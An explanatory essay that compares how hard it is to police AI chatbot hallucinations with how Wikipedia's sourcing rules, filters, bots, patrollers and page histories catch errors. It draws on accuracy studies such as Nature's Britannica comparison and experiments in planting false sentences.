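# Why AI-generated misinformation is harder to police than errors in a reviewed encyclopedia

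## What it takes to police a false claim

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Its rules require editors to back their claims with published sources, and its software keeps earlier versions of each page in public view. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots: a person types a question, and a computer program composes an answer on the spot. Both are now ordinary places to look things up. At least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to seek information in a 2025 Ipsos poll cited by Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*

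People often argue that AI-generated misinformation is harder to police than errors in a reviewed encyclopedia because usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's false claim. On Wikipedia, a false sentence sits on a public page, where a stranger can question or remove it.

### Falsehood, deceit and error

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), uses nearly the same definition, which applies regardless of a claim's source or intent. It includes misleading claims because a true sentence can do the same damage as a false one. It gives the example of a Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination.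 The facts were right, but no evidence at the time linked the death to the vaccine. Facebook users shared the article more than any other story between January and March 2021.

Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who intends to deceive. One example is the "Bicholim conflict", a fictional war that *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) lists among Wikipedia's best-known hoaxes. An honest error is a false claim made by someone who believes it, such as an editor who misreads a date in a book.

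Definitions of misinformation differ on whether it includes deliberate falsehoods. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses "mis-information" for false information that people share without meaning harm, and "dis-information" for falsehoods that they knowingly share to cause it. Of the 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* in the winter of 2022–23, 43% chose "false and misleading information" as their definition, while 30% chose a version that added "spread unintentionally". The narrower definition would exclude Wikipedia's hoaxes, one of the encyclopedia's known weaknesses, from the comparison with AI.

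Policing has to cover both deliberate falsehoods and honest errors. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that motive is often hard to prove without legal or historical documents. A patient who believes a wrong dose is in the same danger whether the writer lied or made a mistake. A volunteer can remove a false date from an article without knowing why it was there. Intent matters mostly afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to thank the writer for the correction or block the account.

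### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A language model is a program that developers train in two stages, which Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) describe in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text from before a cutoff date, and it picks up that text's mistakes and outdated facts along with its patterns. Fine-tuning, typically with human feedback on the model's answers, then trains it to follow instructions as an assistant. When someone asks a question, the model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, based on what is likely to follow the text so far. This basic procedure does not include checking whether the finished sentence is true.

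A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the error has little in common with human perception. A model can present an invented reference as fluently and confidently as a real one. Hallucinations count as misinformation on the definition above, but they fit neither of the human categories well, because nobody set out to deceive and no writer mistakenly believed the claim. Shao argues that they need their own framework, but is inconsistent about whether they are a distinct form of misinformation or something different from it. Whatever the label, a checker cannot ask the model what went wrong and expect a reliable account. If a person copies a hallucination and spreads it knowing it is false, it becomes disinformation.

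Retrieval means searching for documents, usually on the web, and adding the passages that best match the question to the prompt before the model answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates this with an actor who died after the model's training text was collected. An early system, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), searched an index of Wikipedia, and its designers showed that they could update its knowledge by replacing the index. Many assistants now search by default, which gives readers something to check, but the model can still misread what it finds. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Errors that come with a real source can be harder to detect than invented references,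 as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns, because a reader who looks for the source will find it.

### Five conditions

Suppose a text gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. How well anyone can police that error depends on five conditions.

1. Others can find it. People besides the writer and the first reader can see the claim, in the same words.
2. Others can trace its source and its author. A checker can learn where the year came from and who put it there.
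3. Others can challenge it. There is a place to object, and someone there with the power to act.
4. A correction reaches later readers. The next person who looks up the bridge sees the right year.
5. Someone answers for it. A person or an organisation pays some price, if only in reputation, for getting it wrong or leaving it wrong.

A checkpoint is a step at which someone other than the writer can stop, challenge or undo a claim. It may come before publication, as when a newspaper editor reviews an article, or after it, as with most of Wikipedia's review.

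Meeting all five conditions makes a correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. "Jar'Edo Wens", a made-up Aboriginal deity, stayed on Wikipedia from 2006 to 2015, even though anyone could have challenged the page. El Louadi attributes such cases to the difficulty of catching errors on obscure or poorly watched subjects.

The conditions also come in degrees, and a source can be strong on one and weak on another. A printed newspaper has a known publisher who answers for it, but a correction on Thursday doesn't change the copies sold on Monday. Wikipedia is closer to the reverse. An editor's correction replaces the error for everyone who opens the page afterwards. DiResta points out in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that a person misdescribed in an article can also post on its public discussion page, offer counter-evidence and appeal. But Wikipedia's contributors are less answerable,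 because many write under pseudonyms and stand to lose only an account and its standing. DiResta describes Republican members of Congress who want more accountability than this and have demanded the names of the volunteers who arbitrate Wikipedia's disputes.

### The argument and its premises

With these conditions in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Wikipedia's review meets the five conditions well enough to limit error.
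2. The output of language models meets few of them.
3. Language models make plausible text cheaper to write without making it equally cheaper to check.

Therefore, misinformation from AI is harder to police than errors in Wikipedia.

All three premises are empirical claims, and each must be tested separately before the conclusion can stand. One concerns Wikipedia's review. In June 2025, more than 604,000 pages carried at least one "citation needed" tag, which marks a claim without a source. El Louadi reads the number as a sign of unprecedented transparency. That reading is fair, but the tagged pages are also a backlog, since each had a gap that someone had noticed and nobody had yet filled.

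Several sources support the premise about model output. Hallucinations often lack an identifiable author or agenda, and Shao suggests that people may challenge them less directly for that reason. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that a language model inherits the written products of human testimony but supplies no speaker who takes responsibility for what the text asserts. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) reviews the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new kind of problem. Even without a speaker, someone may still be held accountable. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the customer brought a case against the airline. Accountability depends on the law and on who deploys the system, and both can change while the model stays the same.

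The premise about effort depends on the ratio between the work of writing and the work of checking. If a page takes an hour to write and an hour to check, one checker can keep up with one writer. If a model cuts the writing to a minute while the checking still takes half an hour, one writer using the model can occupy thirty checkers. *CANONIC* (2026) asserts that models already produce prose faster than people can verify it, and Sharpton and colleagues base their advice to scientists on the assumption that nobody can check every output with equal rigour. But checking is getting easier too. Language models can help to locate, check and repair citations, according to research that *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reviews. If the effort of checking fell as fast as the effort of writing, the premise would be false.

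Even if AI-generated misinformation is harder to police, how many errors each system makes is a separate question. A model that was wrong once in ten thousand answers might be nearly impossible to police and still mislead fewer people than an encyclopedia that made many mistakes and corrected them slowly.

### Where the text ends up

"AI misinformation" covers at least three situations, and the five conditions apply differently in each.

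A private chatbot answer is the hardest to police because only one person sees it, and a second person who asks the same question may get a different answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A user can object and the model may revise its answer, but that doesn't correct the wrong answer another user got the day before.

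When AI text is published on the open web, other people can find it. In May 2025, American librarians noticed a surge of requests for books that did not exist. Some of the readers had relied on AI-generated reading lists in newspapers, including the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Because the lists appeared in known newspapers, readers could trace them and complain to an editor. The same list on an anonymous website would be just as easy to find, but it would be much harder to identify who was responsible for it.

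AI text that someone inserts into a reviewed source, such as a Wikipedia article, is subject to the same checks as any other contribution. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) described verifying model output against sources and rewriting it heavily before publishing it; one felt he had to "check every word". Their accounts suggest that using a model saves them some writing but little checking.

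Someone can get a false claim from a chatbot and post it on a website, which an editor later cites on Wikipedia. The claim becomes easier to find at each step, but also harder to trace back to the chatbot.

### The writer or the review?

A Wikipedia article and a chatbot's answer differ both in who wrote the text and in whether anyone else reviewed it. The table separates these two factors.

| | Someone else reviews the text | Nobody else reviews the text |
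|---|---|---|
| **A person writes it** | A well-watched Wikipedia article | A post on a personal blog |
| **A language model writes it** | An AI-written Community Note that human raters approve | A chatbot's private answer |

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking feature on the social network X. Contributors propose notes on other people's posts, and a note appears only when raters from different perspectives agree on it. Language models can now write these notes, and DiResta thinks they write them well, in neutral language that readers appreciate. People still decide which notes appear.

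Review does not account for the whole difference. If it did, the AI-written note would be about as easy to police as the Wikipedia article, and the blog post about as hard as the chatbot's answer. But the blog post is easier to police than the chatbot's answer, even though nobody reviewed it, because it stays in one place, strangers can read it, and it usually has an author to write to. A friend's wrong answer over dinner is more like the chatbot's, since it leaves no record and nobody outside the room can object. Even then, the listener knows who made the mistake and can ask how the friend came to believe it.

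Wikipedia's communities have not agreed on how to handle AI-generated text. English Wikipedia permits it under narrow conditions and lets administrators quickly delete model-generated pages that no one has reviewed, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. It has a similar rule for machine translation, which the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes as acceptable only when a human editor supervises and revises the result. Under these rules, whether text is allowed depends on human review. German Wikipedia has considered banning AI text outright. A ban makes sense if the objection is to AI authorship itself, or if volunteers do not have time to review what a model can produce.

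## How Wikipedia's sourcing rules and reviewers catch errors

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check each claim against a published reliable source. A volunteer who reads a stranger's sentence about a bridge usually can't know whether it is true, but looking up the source is much easier.

### What the policy requires

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that a reliable published source exist for every statement in an article, even if the article doesn't cite it. Citations are required only for quotations, anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious claims about people who are alive or died recently. A sentence giving Paris as the capital of France needs no citation, because nobody is likely to dispute it.

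The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores a claim. That editor must supply an inline citation, a footnote attached to the claim, and the source must "directly support" the claim, which means the information is explicitly in it. Even a reliable history that describes a bridge's opening ceremony doesn't support a date for it unless the history gives one.

Any editor may remove material that lacks such a citation, and nobody should restore it without one. The person removing it doesn't have to show that it is false. According to Wikipedia's essay on verifiability challenges, an explanatory page without the force of policy, an editor must cite a source before restoring the text even when the challenger is wrong. This spares both of them an argument about who knows more. The essay also limits challenges to good-faith doubts that any reliable source contains the material, so blanking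 uncited sentences across the site to make a point doesn't count.

Once a claim has a citation, an editor who still wants it removed has to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or a source that doesn't contain the claim. If the source doesn't contain the claim, the citation has failed verification, and the policy lets the editor either tag the sentence or delete it. Wiki Education, which supports students and academics who edit Wikipedia, prefers deletion in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). It had seen chatbots produce many citations that failed verification.

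An editor who doubts an uncited sentence can take the gentler option of tagging it "citation needed", which gives others time to find a source but leaves the sentence on the page in the meantime. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, disliked this habit. In a 2006 message that the policy still quotes, he wrote that "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information" and urged editors to remove such claims aggressively. Editors have not fully followed his advice, since the backlog of tagged pages exceeds half a million.

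A good citation doesn't guarantee that a claim will stay in an article. Editors may agree that a well-sourced detail is too trivial to include, and whoever wants to keep it has to persuade them otherwise. *'But it's sourced'* (2026), a commercial guide to Wikipedia's rules by Notabilias, described the obligations to provide a source and to win agreement as still in force in December 2026.

### Why editors check sources instead of beliefs

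Older versions of the policy stated the principle more bluntly, setting the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth", a phrase that The Wikipedian, in *Verifiability and Truth*, discusses as a stumbling block for newcomers. The reason for the rule is practical, although the wording sounds indifferent to truth. Two editors can each be certain of a different date, and neither can inspect the other's memory or, in most cases, confirm the other's name or qualifications, but both can check the same book. Wikipedia's page *Verifiability, and truth* describes this as passing the buck to third parties who can establish the facts.

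Wikipedia relies on the publishers of its sources for most of its fact-checking. A textbook publisher, for example, may already have paid someone to find the mistakes, so a volunteer only has to compare a sentence in the article with the page it cites. People without expertise in the subject can do a fair amount of that work.

Requiring published sources has drawbacks. If every reliable source repeats a wrong date, the wrong date belongs in the article under Wikipedia's rules. A retired engineer who remembers the right date can't add it until someone publishes it. A true claim can also fail verification because the editor cited the wrong book.

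The ban on original research prevents errors that the sourcing rule alone would allow, because an editor can combine accurately sourced facts into a false story. Suppose one newspaper reports that a minister met a contractor in May, and another reports that the contractor won a government contract in June. Both facts have sources, but an editor may not write that the meeting led to the contract unless a reliable source has drawn that connection.

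### Which sources count

Wikipedia's policy grades sources by how much checking they get before publication. Academic and peer-reviewed publications usually rank highest in subjects such as history, medicine and science. University textbooks, books from respected publishing houses, established magazines and reputable newspapers also count as reliable. Personal websites, social media posts and self-published books mostly don't. An established expert's blog can be an exception, but never as a source about another living person.

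Editors consider the work, its author, the publication and the publisher, but a source's reliability also depends on the claim it supports. A newspaper that is fine for an election result may be a poor source for a drug's side effects, and exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. When editors repeatedly disagree about an outlet, they discuss it publicly and record the outcome in a shared list of ratings, which guides later arguments but doesn't settle them in advance.

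Wikipedia articles may not cite Wikipedia or websites that copy it. This guards against circular sourcing, in which one source copies a false claim from another and is then cited as proof of it. The rule works when an editor can tell that the second source copied the first. If a journalist takes a date from Wikipedia without saying so, the newspaper article won't show where the date came from.

Wikipedia's rules are strictest for material about living people. Its biographies of living persons policy requires editors to remove contentious claims immediately, without waiting for discussion, if they have no source or a poor one. This applies to flattering claims as well as damaging ones. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, may block an account that persistently or egregiously breaks the policy. For an ordinary uncited sentence, editors may instead add a tag requesting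 a source and wait.

### Filters, bots and scores

Sourcing rules remove errors only when editors or software enforce them. On English Wikipedia, most edits go live as soon as they are saved, before anyone else has seen them. Edit filters, blacklists, page protection and draft review can hold text back, but the other checks apply to text that readers can already see.

An edit filter is a rule, written much like a search pattern, that the software applies to an edit before saving it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) gives the example of a user who types random capitals and digits at the top of the article "Sea otter". Filter 50, "Shouting", detects new or unconfirmed accounts that add more than 12 characters to an article, including at least five capital letters in a row. The user sees a warning and can revise the edit or report a mistake. Other filters silently tag an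 edit for later attention, slow down an account that is acting too fast, or refuse to save the text. The guidelines reserve refusal for edits that nearly all good-faith editors would reject or that the community has specifically agreed to stop.

English Wikipedia had about 200 active filters in January 2019. The software checks every edit against all of them, and each added condition slows down saving, which limits how many filters there can be. Some filters target hoaxes, but a filter can only match features of the text, the page and the account, so it can't check a date against a book. The two blacklists are simpler. One blocks links to listed websites, and the other blocks listed page titles.

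Bots check the edit next, usually within seconds of publication. The best known, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to detect vandalism and reverts it without human approval, restoring an earlier version of the page.

Other programs only score edits to show people which to check first. Choosing the score at which an edit counts as suspicious involves a trade-off. An analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, used about 3.4 million edits to German Wikipedia from August 2024 to September 2025. At the cut-off chosen there, the program wrongly flagged 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. People can sort through false alarms at that rate, but a bot that reverted every flagged edit would undo many good ones. Another Phabricator task gives an estimated false-positive rate of about 1% for Automoderator, a tool that reverts edits automatically.

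These scores predict whether editors will revert an edit, not whether the edit is false. An error that nobody noticed during the study period counts as a good edit in the evaluation. A scoring program can therefore look very accurate while missing the same plausible falsehoods that people miss.

### People who look at new text

Volunteers called patrollers check the public list of recent changes. Tools such as Huggle queue suspicious edits, and patrollers decide which to revert. They can revert an edit and warn its author in a couple of clicks. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, described a long list of such tools to PEN America, many of them built by volunteers. Vaseva and Müller-Birn report that editors had earlier worried that leader boards would reward vandal fighters for picking easy cases.

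Obvious damage doesn't last long on a busy page. Analysts on Wikimedia Phabricator examined 31,723 edits to English articles connected with an election campaign and classed 303 of them as low quality. Reviewers and bots reverted 81.5% of those, in a median time of three minutes. ClueBot NG reverted only 10% of the low-quality edits, so other bots and reviewers did most of the reverting. The median time for all reverted edits, regardless of quality, was four to five hours. Political disputes over wording probably explain part of the difference, since a revert doesn't always mean that someone found an error.

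Low-quality edits to the same articles in other languages took longer to revert. On Hindi Wikipedia, the median time was two hours, and ClueBot NG reverted none. Each language edition has a different set of reviewers and tools.

Wikipedia's new pages patrol reviews new articles. According to the patrol's page, the software logs an article for review as soon as its author saves the first version, and reviewers are expected to deal with spam and attacks on people very quickly. Less urgent pages can wait. On 13 June 2025, 11,527 articles were awaiting review, according to a bot's count displayed in *New and in development* by the editor Jengod.

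Newer editors can also submit a draft through Articles for Creation, where an experienced editor approves or declines it. This is one of the few places where a person reviews a whole text before publication. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator reports concern that AI-written submissions are adding to these reviewers' work.

After the first few hours, an article depends largely on its watchers, the editors who have chosen to follow it and see its latest changes on their watchlists. The person watching a page on medieval coinage may be a collector who owns the standard catalogue and can catch errors that a patroller would miss. Other pages have hardly any watchers. Goldin (2026), in *Wikipedia Has Hidden Doors. Here’s Where They Lead*, recommends watcher counts, quality grades and the padlocks that mark protected pages as clues to how far to trust an article.

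### Disputes, protection and blocks

Editors who disagree usually argue on the article's talk page, a public discussion page attached to it. If that fails, they can use noticeboards to bring in people who have no stake in the article. One noticeboard covers whether a source is reliable for a particular statement, and another covers biographies of living people. Under the biographies noticeboard's instructions, editors should try the talk page first, and they should link to a defamatory edit rather than repeat its text.

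Administrators can protect a page that attracts repeated trouble. Semi-protection blocks anonymous and very new editors, while full protection blocks everyone except administrators. Protection can stop vandalism before it is published, but it also blocks newcomers who want to make corrections. Vaseva and Müller-Birn point out that filters are more precise because they can target one kind of edit and leave the page open to everyone else.

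After repeated reverts and warnings, an administrator may decide that an editor has had enough chances and block the account from editing. The filter software could also issue blocks by itself, but as of 2020 English Wikipedia had never used that function. Many editors were uncomfortable with letting a program exclude people indefinitely.

### What it costs to undo a mistake

Wikipedia's review process depends on damage being quicker to repair than to cause. The software keeps a page history, which stores each version of a page with the time of the change and the account or IP address that made it. An editor can compare two versions to see which words changed, then restore the older one in a click or two, whether a vandal has altered a digit or deleted the entire article.

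Vandalizing Wikipedia is rarely worth the effort, because a patroller can remove in seconds what may have taken twenty minutes to write.

To correct a subtle error, an editor has to notice the claim, check it and undo it. The page history makes undoing it almost effortless and helps editors notice new claims by isolating the added words, but checking a date still means opening the source and reading it. The page history therefore saves only a modest amount of work on a plausible falsehood, far less than on obvious nonsense, because most of the work is reading the source.

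Easy reverts can also do harm, because an editor can undo an hour of good work without reading it. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset of French Wikipedia's article histories, treats reverts separately from ordinary deletions for a related reason. A single click may not involve the same judgement as a deletion made after reading, though *WPTokens* presents this as a hypothesis to test.

Counts of reverts are a rough measure of review because they include editors undoing their own edits. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found 12,666 article edits by newcomers that someone reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers reverted 1,375 of these themselves, mostly to fix a small slip or remove a test edit.

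### An invented date in a biography

A false claim with a real footnote is harder to catch than random capitals. For example, a new account might add "She gave her first public concert on 14 March 1971" to the article on a living cellist. The date is invented, and the footnote leads to a real newspaper article about repairs to a concert hall, which doesn't mention her.

The date goes live because the edit contains little for the edit filters to match and the page isn't protected. The sentence is grammatical, the account hasn't deleted anything, and the footnote would get it past a filter for additions without sources. The newspaper isn't on the blacklist. Semi-protection would have stopped a new account, but administrators have no reason to protect a quiet page about a cellist.

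ClueBot NG probably won't revert the edit, because it doesn't look like vandalism. A scoring program may rate the edit as slightly risky if it factors in the editor's inexperience, but that only moves the edit up a long queue. Software that detects sentences in need of a citation would flag one here.

A patroller is the first person who could catch the false date. The patroller sees one new sentence with a neat footnote. Opening the newspaper article and searching for the cellist's name would expose the deception within a minute. If the patroller judges the edit by its appearance and moves on, the date stays on the page and now appears to have passed review.

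The new pages patrol won't see the edit, because the article already exists. If the same person had submitted the whole biography as a draft, a reviewer might have checked each footnote. An editor with the article on their watchlist has a better chance of catching the error than the patroller, especially if they own a book about the cellist and remember an earlier debut, but there may be no such editor.

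The cellist can also write on the talk page that the date is wrong. She only has to point out that the article about the concert hall doesn't mention her, which any editor can confirm, and doesn't have to prove when the concert took place. If nobody answers, she can go to the noticeboard for living people. The stricter policy is of limited use until she objects, because the date of a first concert is hardly contentious. If the invented sentence had given the date of an arrest, an editor who noticed the poor source would have had to remove it at once.

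Once someone has opened the source, the rest is easy. The editor deletes the sentence and notes that it failed verification. The new account can't properly restore it without a source that gives the date. The page history shows which account added the sentence, and that account's list of contributions shows its other edits, where the editor may find four more musicians with invented debuts. One check can expose the whole series, provided the person used the same account.

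The footnote made the falsehood harder to catch. Without it, any patroller could have removed or tagged the sentence on sight. A citation to a concert programme that survives in one archive would be even harder to check. The policy doesn't allow editors to reject a source because it is expensive or difficult to access, with good reason, since such sources contain much of what is worth knowing. But a reviewer would have to find someone with access to the archive, and most people won't do that to check one date.

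Mismatched footnotes are not rare on Wikipedia. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined articles on notable people and found that publicly accessible sources didn't support about 27% of the claims annotated in the body text. Many of those claims may be true, but the figure suggests that plenty of footnotes go unread.

### The layers and the five conditions

Wikipedia best meets the first condition, that others can find the claim. The recent-changes list and watchlists show the cellist's false date even to people who weren't looking for it. Filters and bots remove obvious rubbish, which leaves people more time for edits that need reading.

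An editor can trace a claim through its footnote, which gives the supposed source, and through the page history, which shows the account that added it. In the cellist's case, the footnote leads to a newspaper article about a building, which is enough to discredit the sentence. The page history usually shows only a pseudonym, which an editor can use to find the account's other work but not to learn who the person is.

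Wikipedia's sourcing rule matters as much as its talk pages and noticeboards when someone challenges a claim. A reader who only suspects an error can demand a source, and the editor who wants the claim included has to find one. Most people who object can also edit the page themselves, but on protected pages they have to persuade someone with the necessary rights.

Reverting an error corrects the article for later readers, but it doesn't help someone who has already copied a false date into a concert programme.

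The layers of review are weakest on the last condition, that someone answers for the error. A block does little to deter the person who invented the cellist's debut, because they can open another account. Editors call this sock puppetry when it is done to evade a ban. The Wikimedia Foundation is easier to identify, but it doesn't normally decide what an article contains. *Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* describes the system as "user-led moderation", in which the community does the work that a social media company would direct from the top. The European Union has nevertheless designated Wikipedia a Very Large Online Platform, under a law that addresses risks from online disinformation. Regulators can therefore question the Foundation about the system as a whole, although the editor responsible for a particular sentence may be known only by an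 account name.

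## How accurate reviewed articles are, and where review fails

Wikipedia's reviewers could follow every rule and still leave many errors in the articles. Some researchers have measured these errors by counting the mistakes in articles on a given day, and others by timing how long a known falsehood stayed in an article.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, the best-known count of encyclopedia errors. Nature's journalists took pairs of entries on 50 scientific topics from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica and sent each pair to an expert without saying which entry was which. From the 42 usable reviews, they counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. Only eight of the errors were serious, such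 as misinterpretations of an important concept, four in each encyclopedia.

One entry accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on him and 8 in Britannica's. Without those two entries, the totals would be 143 errors for Wikipedia and 115 for Britannica, and Wikipedia's excess would fall from 32% to 24%. A blog post, *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, reports that the two encyclopedias tended to have many errors on the same topics (a correlation of 0.57). Some topics may be harder to write about, or some reviewers may have been pickier.

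Three months later, Encyclopædia Britannica published *Fatally Flawed* (2006), in which it demanded a full retraction. Some of the text that Nature tested came from outside the main encyclopedia. The article on Dolly the sheep was from a yearbook, and the one on ethanol was from an encyclopedia for students. The reviewer of "lipids" saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and criticized it for omitting things that the rest of the article covered. For "aldol reaction", Nature had combined passages from two articles. Britannica also objected that nobody had checked the reviewers, one of whom wrongly corrected its spelling of the Italian town of Crotone. It also objected to the headline's claim that Wikipedia "comes close", since Nature had found a third more errors in Wikipedia.

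Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. Its aim had been to compare what the two encyclopedias' websites offered on each topic, including yearbooks, and it had used excerpts from both. It conceded that it hadn't checked the reviewers' assertions, but argued that reviewers who didn't know an article's source would be wrong about both encyclopedias equally often. That is a good response to the concern about reviewers' mistakes, but a weaker one to the concern about excerpts, because the reviewers still hadn't seen the omitted pages.

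The dispute matters less than its tone suggests. Nature noted that Britannica had contested fewer than half of the reviewers' points. If Britannica was right to reject half of the 123 errors attributed to it, and every error attributed to Wikipedia was real, Wikipedia would have had about 2.6 times as many errors. Its typical science entry would still have contained about four errors, few of them serious, at a time when Wikipedia had no organised patrol of new articles.

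### Settled facts and recent ones

Later comparisons had different results for different subjects. A 2008 paper in *Reference Services Review* compared nine Wikipedia history articles with their counterparts in Britannica and two American reference works. Wikipedia was 80% accurate, against 95 to 96% for the others. In 2012 Reavley and colleagues asked experts to rate articles on mental health, and Wikipedia scored higher than Britannica and a psychiatry textbook on everything except readability.

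The highest accuracy figure is for drug information. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared German articles with pharmacology textbooks and found 99.7% of the statements correct, with similar results in English. But the comparison covered only material that the textbooks had in common. These are the best-established facts in the subject, and any pharmacy student who reads the article could spot a mistake in them.

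Newer facts about drugs fared much worse. A 2014 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs that had received new safety warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration. Editors had added the warning within two weeks on 41% of the pages, but 36% still lacked it more than a year later. An editor needs only a textbook to correct a wrong dose, but adding a missing warning requires someone to follow the regulator's announcements and then think to update Wikipedia.

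### How often a citation fails

Nature's reviewers relied on their own expertise, whereas Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires the cited source to contain the claim. Walden and colleagues got their 27% failure rate for biographies by checking claims against this rule. They split 1,485 biographies into single claims, about 100,000 of them from cited sentences in the body, and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score each of these against its source. They also checked the introductions, which usually have no footnotes because they summarise the rest of the article. About 19% of the claims there had no support in the body. These were often dates and places of birth or death.

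The 27% is a rough figure. When the researchers judged a trial set of 160 claims by hand, they agreed only moderately with one another and with the model. They could test only sources that are free to read online, so a claim may have failed even though a printed book supported it. Other choices probably made Wikipedia look better. They picked biographies because these tend to consist of straightforward facts, and they suspect that claims without a footnote in the same sentence would do worse.

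Professional writers also cite references that don't support their statements, which medical researchers call quotation errors. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with major errors making up nearly half. Many of the articles had presumably been peer reviewed.

The measured rate of citation errors depends partly on how one counts them. Suppose an article cites only one clinical trial, makes three statements about it, and gets one wrong. The error rate is 100% per source but 33% per statement. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, counted per statement and found a lower rate than the 20 to 25% or so reported in earlier reviews.

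The choice of sample can distort the result even more. The developers of SIDE, a citation-checking system, showed Wikipedia users a claim, its existing citation and a replacement that SIDE had found. According to *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022), the users preferred the existing citation in only 16% of cases. But SIDE had selected citations it already rated as weak, so the figure is poor evidence of the quality of Wikipedia's citations in general.

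Readers need a human baseline to interpret a failure rate for AI text, including the one in Wiki Education's audit of suspected chatbot writing. If 20% of a chatbot's citations failed to support its claims, that would be a poor result, but within the range that researchers have reported for people. To show that the chatbot was worse, a researcher would have to test AI and human text with the same counting method and the same access to sources.

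### Contradictions between articles

A claim can match its source and still contradict another Wikipedia article. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. Their software, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts a given fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is 1.6% to 5.0%. The 3.3% estimate is also a minimum, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. Many of the 23 facts may still be right, since only one of two conflicting statements has to be wrong.

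Most of the contradictions are mundane. In a larger collection by the same researchers, 55% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. In one example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title to 1492, the year he was born.

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. All the rates they quote are higher than the overall 3.3%, so they can't have been calculated from the same sample in the same way. The ranking of subjects is plausible, but the percentages aren't reliable enough to use.

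Wikipedia's review isn't set up to find such errors. A patroller looks at one edit, and someone watching the nobleman's biography has no particular reason to open a table of dukes. Editors can judge a contradiction well enough once they have both passages. In a trial, eight experienced editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools, including search engines and chatbots.

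### Planting errors on purpose

A few academics have inserted falsehoods themselves to see how quickly reviewers remove them, which counting errors doesn't show. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early attempt by Alexander Halavais, a professor who added obscure errors that he expected to last. One credited a Disney film with an editing Oscar it never won. Volunteers removed all the errors within three hours.

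That result may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because an editor who catches one false edit can look up the account's other edits, as with the cellist's invented debut. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to reduce this effect when he planted false sentences in articles about philosophers in November and December 2007. His raw data, in *Fibs in Wikipedia*, cover 36 insertions. Within 48 hours, editors had reverted 15 and tagged another three as needing a source, leaving 18 untouched.

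Editors who reacted at all usually did so quickly. In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) reports a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, with 13 of the 15 reverts made within six hours. Two editors made six of the reverts. Each found one false sentence, and the trail of edits helped them find and undo two more. One of them described his work on Wikipedia as mostly vandal patrol.

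The list shows no clear sign that editors were better at catching false sentences about famous philosophers. They removed one about Hegel running naked through a foyer while chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, though it took them nearly eight hours. They left one about Kant's poetry, which supposedly circulated among his friends in handwritten copies, and another saying that the little-known Salomon Maimon died after a duel. Kant's article must have had plenty of readers, but the sentence about his poetry sounds like something a biography would include. None of these sentences cited a source, so any editor could have deleted them without knowing anything about the philosophers.

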